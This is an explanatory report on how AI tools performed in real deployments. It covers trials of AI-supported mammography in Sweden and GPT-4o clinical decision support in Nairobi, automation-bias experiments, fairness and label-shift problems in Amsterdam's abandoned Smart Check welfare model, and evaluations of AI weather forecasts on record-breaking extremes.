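Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the Swedish screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in The Lancet in January 2026, reports the full results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. The trial therefore compared two ways of running a screening service, and the model was only one part of the new one.

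The trial's main endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The researchers wanted to show non-inferiority, meaning that the rate with AI was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance at 20%. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference of about 11 women in a trial of more than 100,000. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.20, so the trial showed non-inferiority, but it is above 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported a 12% reduction without that caution.

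Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sánchez also cites earlier analyses of the trial, in which radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and cancers found at screening rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

Sensitivity here means the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. Nearly all the improvement came from finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, since there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The next screening round may have found many of the extra cancers later, when they could be harder to treat. Others may never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. The trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it can't show how many of the extra cancers belong to each group.

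### A language model in Nairobi clinics

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a window that the officer has to acknowledge, but the officer may overrule the signal.

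*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. In each clinic, Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. Independent doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. The difference was not statistically significant.

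The raters saw only the written record, so an officer could appear to have given better care if the tool had prompted them to write fuller notes. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A trial more independent of OpenAI ran from April to July 2025, and its results appeared in 2026. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits but had no role in the study. The endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

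Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction because the trial randomized officers rather than patients, which left the groups uneven at some clinics, including one with 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the tool group. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits again judged the diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool.

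The trial was large enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but halving the rate is a lot to expect of any tool in clinics where failure was already so rare.

| Study | What chance assigned | Numbers | Main endpoint | Result with and without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 2018–2019 | Calls the model had flagged | 654 confirmed arrests | Dispatcher recognises the arrest | 93.1% and 90.5%, not significant |
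| Sweden, 2021–2022 | Women | 105,934 women | Interval cancers | 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000, non-inferior |
| Nairobi rollout, early 2025 | Clinicians | 39,849 visits, 5,666 rated | Errors visible in the record | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Nairobi trial, mid-2025 | Clinicians | 9,691 patients | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% and 2.0%, not significant |

The Swedish software changed how the work was divided, and a radiologist can check a marked area by looking at it. In Copenhagen and Nairobi, an alert interrupted someone already dealing with a caller or a patient. Sánchez suggests that advice helps most when it is easy to check, and that checking an open-ended diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. This would fit the results but is still a hypothesis.

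### Automation bias, disuse and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Disuse is the opposite failure, in which people ignore correct advice. One cause is alert fatigue, when people receive so many alerts that they stop paying attention to them.

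Penda measured disuse unusually well in the Nairobi rollout. AI Consult also ran, with its output hidden, for the clinicians without access, so Penda could count how many of their visits would have ended with an unresolved red signal. At the start, the figure was 35–40% in both groups, which means showing clinicians the signals made hardly any difference.

Penda then made the software faster, coached its staff and told each clinician how they compared with colleagues, without changing the model. The share of visits with unresolved red signals fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Faster alerts and better uptake increased the reduction in treatment errors from 4% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, to 13% afterwards.

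The later trial offered no such incentives. Its expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them wholly or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought their response was unjustified in 72% of cases. These responses may partly explain the missing benefit to patients.

Hospitals have a longer history with alert fatigue. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) counted 3.7 million interrupting alerts at one American institution in six months. Staff overrode about 95% of alerts of the 11 types they dismissed most often, and 75% of the rest. But an override isn't proof of fatigue. As *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out, the alert may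 have been a duplicate, or the clinician may have had a good reason to override it.

*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) provides better evidence. In its survey, 55% of doctors admitted to dismissing alerts unread. When the researchers removed about 13,000 alerts a month, prescribing did not change significantly, so those alerts probably had little effect.

### Planting wrong advice

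Automation bias is hard to measure in live use, because wrong advice may be rare and nobody knows at the time that it is wrong. In a simulation, researchers can plant the errors. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

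Another experiment tested errors of omission. On cancers that an AI had missed, ten British breast-screening readers had a median sensitivity of 71% when working unaided and 39% when they could see that the AI had marked nothing. Training does not fully protect people. In a trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI, those who received planted errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received none. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped.

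A hospital that wants to run such a test needs cases with known answers. It should show each case with correct advice to some participants and wrong advice to others, so that an unusually hard case doesn't distort the comparison. The wrong advice should be plausible and include both false alarms and missed problems. The hospital can measure disuse in the same session by giving correct advice on cases that people often get wrong.

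The test also needs a group that sees no advice, because people make some of the same mistakes without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but showed them only in some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it made the same mistake 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Automation bias therefore accounts for at most about 17 of the 56 percentage points, and that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

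Overall, the assistant did more good than harm. The share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. The researchers studied the assistant's own errors instead of planting them, so they could not choose how many there would be.

Another method is to ask participants for a judgement before and after they see the advice. Automation bias is then the share of correct first judgements that participants change to incorrect ones after seeing wrong advice, a measure *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes from earlier research. But according to *Trusting the Tool*, making people decide first also reduces their reliance on the advice. A tool that normally shows its advice immediately could therefore look safer in this test than in use.

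These experiments usually plant errors far more often than the model makes them in service, so they measure how susceptible people are, not how often harm occurs. To estimate how often harm occurs, a hospital has to multiply that susceptibility by the model's error rate in service. If the model is wrong in 2% of cases and its advice turns a right decision into a wrong one in 40% of those, it causes eight wrong decisions in every 1,000 cases. This estimate assumes that staff behave as they did in the simulation. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a trial with real patients, a statistical classifier could not tell the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who did not. That is evidence that doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but the trial did not test how they responded to wrong ones.

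### Time, rare harms and attackers

Trials are slow and laborious. The Swedish trial, which used version 1.7 of the software, enrolled its first women in April 2021, almost five years before the full results appeared. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but did no better on interval cancers. The update is probably an improvement, but no trial of that size has yet shown what radiologists do with it. In the Nairobi trial, the model cost four US cents per patient to run, but research assistants had to phone patients twice and a panel of doctors had to judge the outcomes.

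Detecting rare harms takes far more patients than most trials can enrol. Agweyu and colleagues attributed no serious adverse event to AI Consult among 4,693 patients. By the rule of three, this suggests only that such events affect fewer than about 1 in 1,600 patients, and even that assumes reviewers would recognise every harm the tool caused. The trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions.

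Rare benefits are just as easy to miss. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. A child sent home with such a defect might seem no worse two weeks later, so the trial's endpoint could miss the benefit of catching it.

An organisation can address part of this with a staged rollout. If it intends to introduce a tool anyway, it can randomly choose who gets it first and take most of its data from records it already keeps, as Penda did. Penda's rollout also showed that the software slowed down as more clinicians used it, so alerts arrived too late to be useful. Earlier testing had missed this fault. In a stepped-wedge trial, sites switch to the new tool in random order until all of them have it. Sánchez cites one at four American-style comprehensive stroke centres, where software that detects blocked arteries on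 scans shortened the time to clot removal by about 11 minutes. Analysts of such trials have to separate the tool's effect from other changes over the same months.

An organisation can also keep randomising after launch by giving each update to some staff while others keep the old version for a time. This provides continuing evidence about the current model. At the pace of the first Nairobi study, 100,000 visits would take about six months. But that study had follow-up data for fewer than 40% of its visits, so 100,000 known patient outcomes would take well over a year. By then the figures would combine several versions, and a harm caused by only one of them could be hidden by the average. Comparing new with old also can't show whether either version is better than no tool, and withholding the tool to find out becomes harder to justify once staff believe it works.

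*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a larger study of a rollout in Germany, which included 463,094 women and was not randomised. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while recalling about the same share of women for further tests. This agrees with the Swedish trial, but without randomisation, differences between the groups could account for some of the gain.

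None of these trials included an attacker, so their results do not apply to a system in which someone has altered the mammograms or clinic notes. Running the trials for longer would not change this. Experiments with planted errors are a partial test, because they measure how often clinicians catch wrong advice, and advice from a compromised model would look to them like any other wrong advice. But a real attacker could choose the cases that staff are least able to check.

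## Amsterdam's welfare application screening

In the clinical trials, a later diagnosis or a patient's recovery could show whether the advice was right. Welfare offices rarely have such an outcome, because another official judges suspicious applications. Amsterdam had this difficulty with Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to select welfare applications for closer review. The city tested it on past applications, corrected a bias, tried it on live applications in 2023 and abandoned it that November.

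### What a flag meant

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks over the application and can send a doubtful one to the enforcement department. The city wanted Smart Check to take over that first screening. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by investigative journalists, identifies the model as an explainable boosting machine. In its basic form, this kind of model learns a separate curve f for each feature x and adds up the results:

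score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅))))

Staff can therefore see how much each feature contributed to a score. Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on for investigation.

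A flag led to human review, not automatic rejection. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one enforcement officer checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and an official in another department made the decision. But investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes, and payments could be delayed in the meantime. City figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) indicate that more than half of such investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped the model would flag fewer people and be right more often.

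### Training and the pre-pilot

The developers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. They then ran it on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged. This "pre-pilot", which had no consequences for the applicants, resembled a silent trial. The team also measured the bias of the city's caseworkers, which few developers of such systems do.

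The model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and men 14% more often than women. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

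### Four ways to count a wrong flag

Whether a model is fair depends on which of its errors people compare. A confusion matrix counts a model's correct and incorrect decisions. The matrix below is calculated from several error rates that Lighthouse Reports published for the first model.

| Per 100 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worth investigating (TP) | 35.4 | 20.9 |
| Flagged, not worth investigating (FP) | 17.7 | 13.7 |
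| Not flagged, worth investigating (FN) | 24.3 | 26.1 |
| Not flagged, not worth investigating (TN) | 22.6 | 39.3 |

According to these figures, about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants were worth investigating. Rates that high suggest the figures come from the training and test data, not from a normal stream of applications. The same matrix gives four measures of fairness.

| Measure | Formula | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
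|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity: how many people in the group does the model flag? | (TP + FP) / all | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive share: how many people in the group does it wrongly flag? | FP / all | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate: how many of those not worth investigating does it flag? | FP / (FP + TN) | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| False discovery rate: how many of its flags are wrong? | FP / (TP + FP) | 33.3% | 39.6% |

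Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the false discovery rate, on which Dutch applicants did worse. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This made the gap look smaller than the false positive rate would have. Among all applicants, the non-Dutch were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but among those whose applications did not warrant investigation, they were 70% more likely to be flagged.

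These measures can't all be equal if the groups differ in how many applications are worth investigating. Let p be that share, and let TPR be the proportion of those applications that the model catches. Writing FPR for the false positive rate and FDR for the false discovery rate,

FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × TPR

Suppose that in each group the model catches half of the applications worth investigating, and a third of its flags are wrong. In a group where p is 60%, it makes 30 correct flags and 15 wrong ones per 100 people. The wrong flags fall on 15 of the 40 people who did not warrant investigation, or 38%. Where p is 47%, it makes about 24 correct flags and 12 wrong ones, which fall on 12 of 53 people, or 22%. If the catch rate and the share of wrong flags are the same in both groups, these percentages can be equal only if the model never flags anyone wrongly or catches nobody.

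The formula doesn't imply Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. A model that makes fewer mistakes overall can narrow several gaps at once, although it can't close them all while it still makes mistakes.

### Reweighting the training data

The team tried to remove the nationality bias by changing how much each training case counted. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to those of people with a Western nationality and less to those of people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for the other cases.

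Suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases have the label. A standard formula weights the labelled non-Western cases by 50/60 and the labelled Western cases by 50/40, so that each group's labelled cases count as 50. If the unlabelled cases are also weighted to count as 50 in each group, nationality no longer predicts the label in the training data, and features that indicate nationality become less useful for predicting it.

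After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. The first model had already wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, and the correction widened that difference. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

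### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the live pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city's pages give April as its start. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. The number of investigations rose when it was supposed to fall, and the chance of finding an application worth investigating was almost the same as with caseworkers.

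openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method, that false positives fell and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports has the stronger evidence on false positives because it published counts from the pilot, whereas the city's page gives no figures. Its audit also has weaknesses. Data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned totals. They could not fully reproduce some of the city's earlier results.

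The pilot did not provide a sound comparison between the model and caseworkers, whichever account of it is correct. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there was no comparison group for the same months. The Pulitzer Center's article instead describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. The city could have made a sound comparison by randomly assigning some applications to the model and the rest to caseworkers, without telling investigators which had selected each application.

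### A threshold for a different population

Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in their ordinary work. If this is pure label shift, in which the mix of cases changes but each kind looks the same as before, an exact correction exists. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, gives the version popular among credit-risk analysts. If s is the model's score, p the share of positive cases in training and q the share in use, then

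corrected score = (q/p)s / [(q/p)s + ((1 − q)/(1 − p))(1 − s)]

For a calibrated score of 0.56, a training share of 50% and a live share of 7%, the numerator is 0.14 × 0.56 = 0.078, and the second term of the denominator is 1.86 × 0.44 = 0.818. The corrected score is 0.078 / 0.897, or about 0.09. An applicant at the threshold would have seemed more likely than not to need investigating, but the true chance would have been about one in eleven. For a flag to mean a true probability of at least 0.56, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94.

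Amsterdam's real figure could be quite different. The calculation assumes that the scores were calibrated, but *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first. The 7% is also the share of people staff flagged for investigation, and many of those investigations found nothing. The Participation Council, a city advisory body that included welfare recipients and their advocates, put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. With that figure, the corrected score falls to 0.04.

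Label shift is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. The training cases came from past investigations, so even the people who turned out to have done nothing wrong had usually looked suspicious to someone. Most applicants in the pilot had never attracted suspicion. The cases not worth investigating therefore probably differed between the training and pilot data, and the formula does not correct for that.

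Tasche describes using the AUC to check whether label shift is the only change. Label shift alone leaves the AUC unchanged, so if the AUC has changed, something else has too. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) similarly tests whether a lending model's miscalibration fits label shift before attributing the miscalibration to it. To run such a check, Amsterdam would have needed to investigate some of the applicants whom the model did not flag.

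A higher threshold would have reduced needless investigations in every group, but it would also have missed more errors. Neither a new threshold nor the label-shift correction changes the order in which the model ranks applicants. If the model tends to rank blameless women above blameless men, it will still wrongly flag women at a higher rate at most thresholds. Fixing that requires different features, different training data or a different model.

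### What 1,600 applications can show

The pilot may have been too small to establish that the model was biased against women. If, for example, half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 98 of 800 women and 80 of 800 men, the rate of wrong flags would be about 22% higher for women, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% lower to 62% higher. The same relative difference could be statistically significant if the overall rate of wrong flags were higher.

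In this example, the city would need about 6,400 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. Collecting them would take a year or more at the pilot's pace. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing.

Chance could also explain part of the reversal between the pre-pilot and the pilot. Alternatively, reweighting may have overcorrected the model, the mix of applicants may have changed, or officials may have judged live cases differently. Small numbers make bias even harder to assess for combinations of characteristics. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment by nationality might hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes. A pilot of this size would include very few people in some of those groups.

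### Labels made by people

The labels in Smart Check's data recorded officials' conclusions, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If officials judge one group more harshly, the model can learn to do the same, and a fairness test that uses their labels may not detect the bias.

Suppose that two groups, A and B, each have serious errors in 20 of every 100 applications. Officials find all of these errors, but they also wrongly label a tenth of the sound applications from group A as having serious errors. The records then show serious errors in 28 of every 100 applications from group A and 20 of every 100 from group B. A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would have no false positives in either group when measured against the labels, but it would wrongly flag eight of every 100 applications from group A.

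*Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports on an internal analysis at the Dutch benefits agency UWV, which found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The figures alone do not prove that officials treated similar cases differently, but a model trained on those fines would learn the pattern whatever its cause.

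Biased judgements by investigators might also help explain the pilot's results. The caseworkers' process and the pilot both produced more apparent false flags for women and Dutch nationals. If investigators cleared these groups more readily, more of the flags against them would look wrong, whether caseworkers or the model had raised them. This is only a hypothesis, and it does not explain why the pre-pilot showed the opposite pattern. The city could test it by giving several investigators the same files with names, gender and nationality removed and comparing their verdicts with the originals.

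Missing labels are another problem. If officials investigate only flagged applications, they don't find out how many errors the model missed, and future training data will contain only the kinds of cases it already flags. Investigating a small random sample of all applications would provide some of the missing labels, but it would also bother some people who aren't suspected of anything.

### Whether applicants could game the score

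The city's register entry describes impact assessments, a bias analysis and training to stop staff from trusting the model too much. Neither the entry nor the Lighthouse Reports audit describes a test of whether applicants could lower their scores by changing their answers.

Some inputs would have been hard to falsify because they came from the population register or the city's records of earlier benefits. Others, such as assets and income, came from the application. Amsterdam also published the kinds of data the model used, which let outsiders examine the system but also let applicants see which answers mattered.

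*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically for an agency that can check only a fraction of claims and whose applicants may misreport when they would gain from it. In its model, heavier penalties and cheaper audits can only help the agency and overall welfare. The result applies to people who misreport strategically, so it is a poor guide to penalties for applicants who make honest mistakes on a complicated form.

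Before the pilot, Amsterdam could have run a simple test of how easily applicants could avoid being flagged. Staff would take past applications with known errors, change one answer at a time in ways the supporting documents would not contradict, and count how many flags disappeared. If a small change to declared savings removed many flags, the model would mostly catch people who did not know how to avoid being flagged.

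### The case for the project and the case against

The city had good reasons to try Smart Check. Until 2007 it had visited every applicant at home, and its current process still put many people through needless investigations. It projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Development cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city's data protection officer was among those who approved the project, and the team decided against a full launch when the results were poor. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, argues that by ending it, the city also chose to return to caseworkers with their own biases.

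The Participation Council called for the project to stop in March 2022. It thought too few applications were fraudulent to justify processing so much personal data. The developers responded by removing age and other variables, but they continued the project. De Zwart objected in principle to judging people by patterns in other people's past behaviour, and in November 2023 he advised the city to stop. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. The council agreed in April 2024.

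Berkers would judge the model against caseworkers, and on that view a larger and better pilot could have justified using it. De Zwart's objection would apply even if the model outperformed caseworkers on every measure. Amnesty International also wants governments to stop using risk-profiling algorithms altogether, according to van Trigt's article *Amnesty International* (2026). The pilot could not settle that dispute, but it showed that Smart Check had not met the city's own conditions.

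De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. The Dutch national benefits agency has also used a model to help people since 2022. The model identifies parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, and the agency offers them personal guidance, which more than 1,800 had accepted by June 2024. But in May 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit warned that staff looking for abuse could read the notes of the advisers who give this guidance. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the agency was still using the model in December 2026 and had not registered it. Using a model to offer people help can expose them to investigation if the agency does not keep the two uses separate.

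### A larger model in Britain

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which has far more data than Amsterdam had, uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, a state benefit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a fairness assessment for 2024 to 2025, counts 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion and estimates fraud and error at between zero and £60 million. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, reports that the department's analyses found statistically significant disparities by age, reported illness, nationality and couple status, both in whom the model referred and in what happened to them.

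Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* estimates that the model profiles about a million people a year. At that scale, even a very small disparity can be statistically significant, so its size and the harm to those affected matter more than the significance test. The public can scrutinise these only if the department publishes the figures. In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic. The reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) gave no such rates and stated that the department does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A month later, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department was testing another model to choose claims for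 review, while staff made all the decisions.

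## AI weather forecasts and record-breaking extremes

Amsterdam could not find out how many errors its model had missed, because officials rarely investigated the applications it did not flag. Weather forecasters, however, see the actual weather within days, whatever they predicted, so they know the average error of their forecasts very well. They know much less about the error on the worst days, which are rare and sometimes have no precedent.

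Grid operators and emergency services depend most on forecasts when the weather breaks records. Grid operators use temperature forecasts to predict electricity demand and wind speed forecasts to predict wind farm output. Emergency services use forecasts to decide when to call in extra ambulance crews or evacuate a town. Both have equipment and plans designed around past extremes, so they may have little margin left when the weather exceeds them.

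Record-breaking weather is no longer unusual. *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to August 2026* (2026), by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes the warmest summer on record in western Europe. A heatwave in late May broke many national and local records for that month, and another in late June broke all-time records in several central and northern European countries.

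A physics-based model forecasts by solving equations for the motion of the atmosphere, and the equations are the same at 43 °C as at 23 °C. An AI model instead learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Most AI models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The patterns they learn may not hold for weather more extreme than any in those data.

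### The evidence against the AI models

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, HRES, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). They defined the existing records as the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each land cell of a global grid and each calendar month. In 2020 the weather broke the heat record in 162,751 cases, the cold record in 32,991 and the wind record in 53,345. Each case is one cell at one time, so a single heatwave can account for thousands of cases.

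Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the time between the forecast and the weather it describes), and all three AI models predicted wind better at nearly all of them. In record-breaking cases, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in forecasts only a few days ahead. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

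The researchers found the same pattern in 2018 and concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation. They advised weather services to keep running physics-based models alongside AI. In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events. Zhang and colleagues did not test AI models that forecast probabilities, but expected them to have similar trouble because they learn from the same data. Two papers from October 2026 tested such models, and both dispute the conclusion.

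### Why a perfect average looks too low

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each produce a single forecast. Developers often train models of this kind to minimise squared error, which favours forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 °C or 42 °C, the best forecast by this measure is 40 °C, which will not occur. HRES is a single physical simulation, so it shows one possible outcome and may match an extreme, miss it or overshoot it. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that comparing these AI models with HRES confuses the type of forecast with its quality.

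Choosing the test cases after the event creates another difficulty. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, derive it formally. Let Z be the temperature, I the information available to the forecaster, and μ = E[Z | I] the ideal average forecast. Over all outcomes its expected error is zero. If researchers keep only the cases in which Z exceeded a threshold u, they discard the lower outcomes that μ also had to cover, and

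E[μ − Z | I, Z > u] < 0

Raising u can only leave this error the same or make it more negative. Suppose the temperature follows a normal distribution with an average of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the forecaster correctly predicts an average of 41 °C.

| Days included in the test | Average temperature on those days | Error of the perfect average |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.0 °C | 0 |
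| Above 40 °C | 41.3 °C | −0.3 °C |
| Above 41 °C | 41.8 °C | −0.8 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 42.5 °C | −1.5 °C |
| Above 43 °C | 43.4 °C | −2.4 °C |

The error grows steadily with the threshold, much as Zhang and colleagues observed, although nothing caps this forecast.

Zhang and colleagues tried to guard against the selection problem, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma, by counting false alarms as well as misses. They also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better. When Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar check on a coarser grid, which model did better on heat depended on the dataset they used as the truth. The growing error is therefore weak evidence of a cap, but the argument about averages doesn't prove there is none.

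There is also evidence that the single AI forecasts contain more information about extremes than their raw values show. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converted each model's forecasts into probabilities by the same statistical method before comparing them. GraphCast then beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time tested. However, the study fitted the conversion to the same data it used for the test, so a weather service could not count on the same gains for future records.

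Zhang and colleagues' result still means that an emergency planner who prepares for the single temperature GraphCast forecasts will tend to underprepare when a record is broken.

### Scoring a forecast of 41 °C

Weather services usually express uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in random elements of the model. If 42 of 50 members exceed 40 °C, the forecast probability of exceeding 40 °C is 84%. To evaluate these probabilities, researchers need a proper score, which gives forecasters the best expected result when they state the probabilities they believe. Lower values are better for all three scores below.

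The Brier score tests whether the forecast gave the right probability of an event. If p is the forecast probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't,

Brier score = (p − o)²

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) tests the whole range of forecast temperatures. Let F(z) be the forecast probability of a temperature no higher than z, and x the temperature that occurred. The term 1{x ≤ z} equals 1 if x was no higher than z, and 0 otherwise. Then

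CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{x ≤ z})² dz

This amounts to adding up Brier scores for every possible threshold. The result is in degrees, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the ordinary absolute error. An equivalent formula is easier to calculate. If X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecast,

CRPS = E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|

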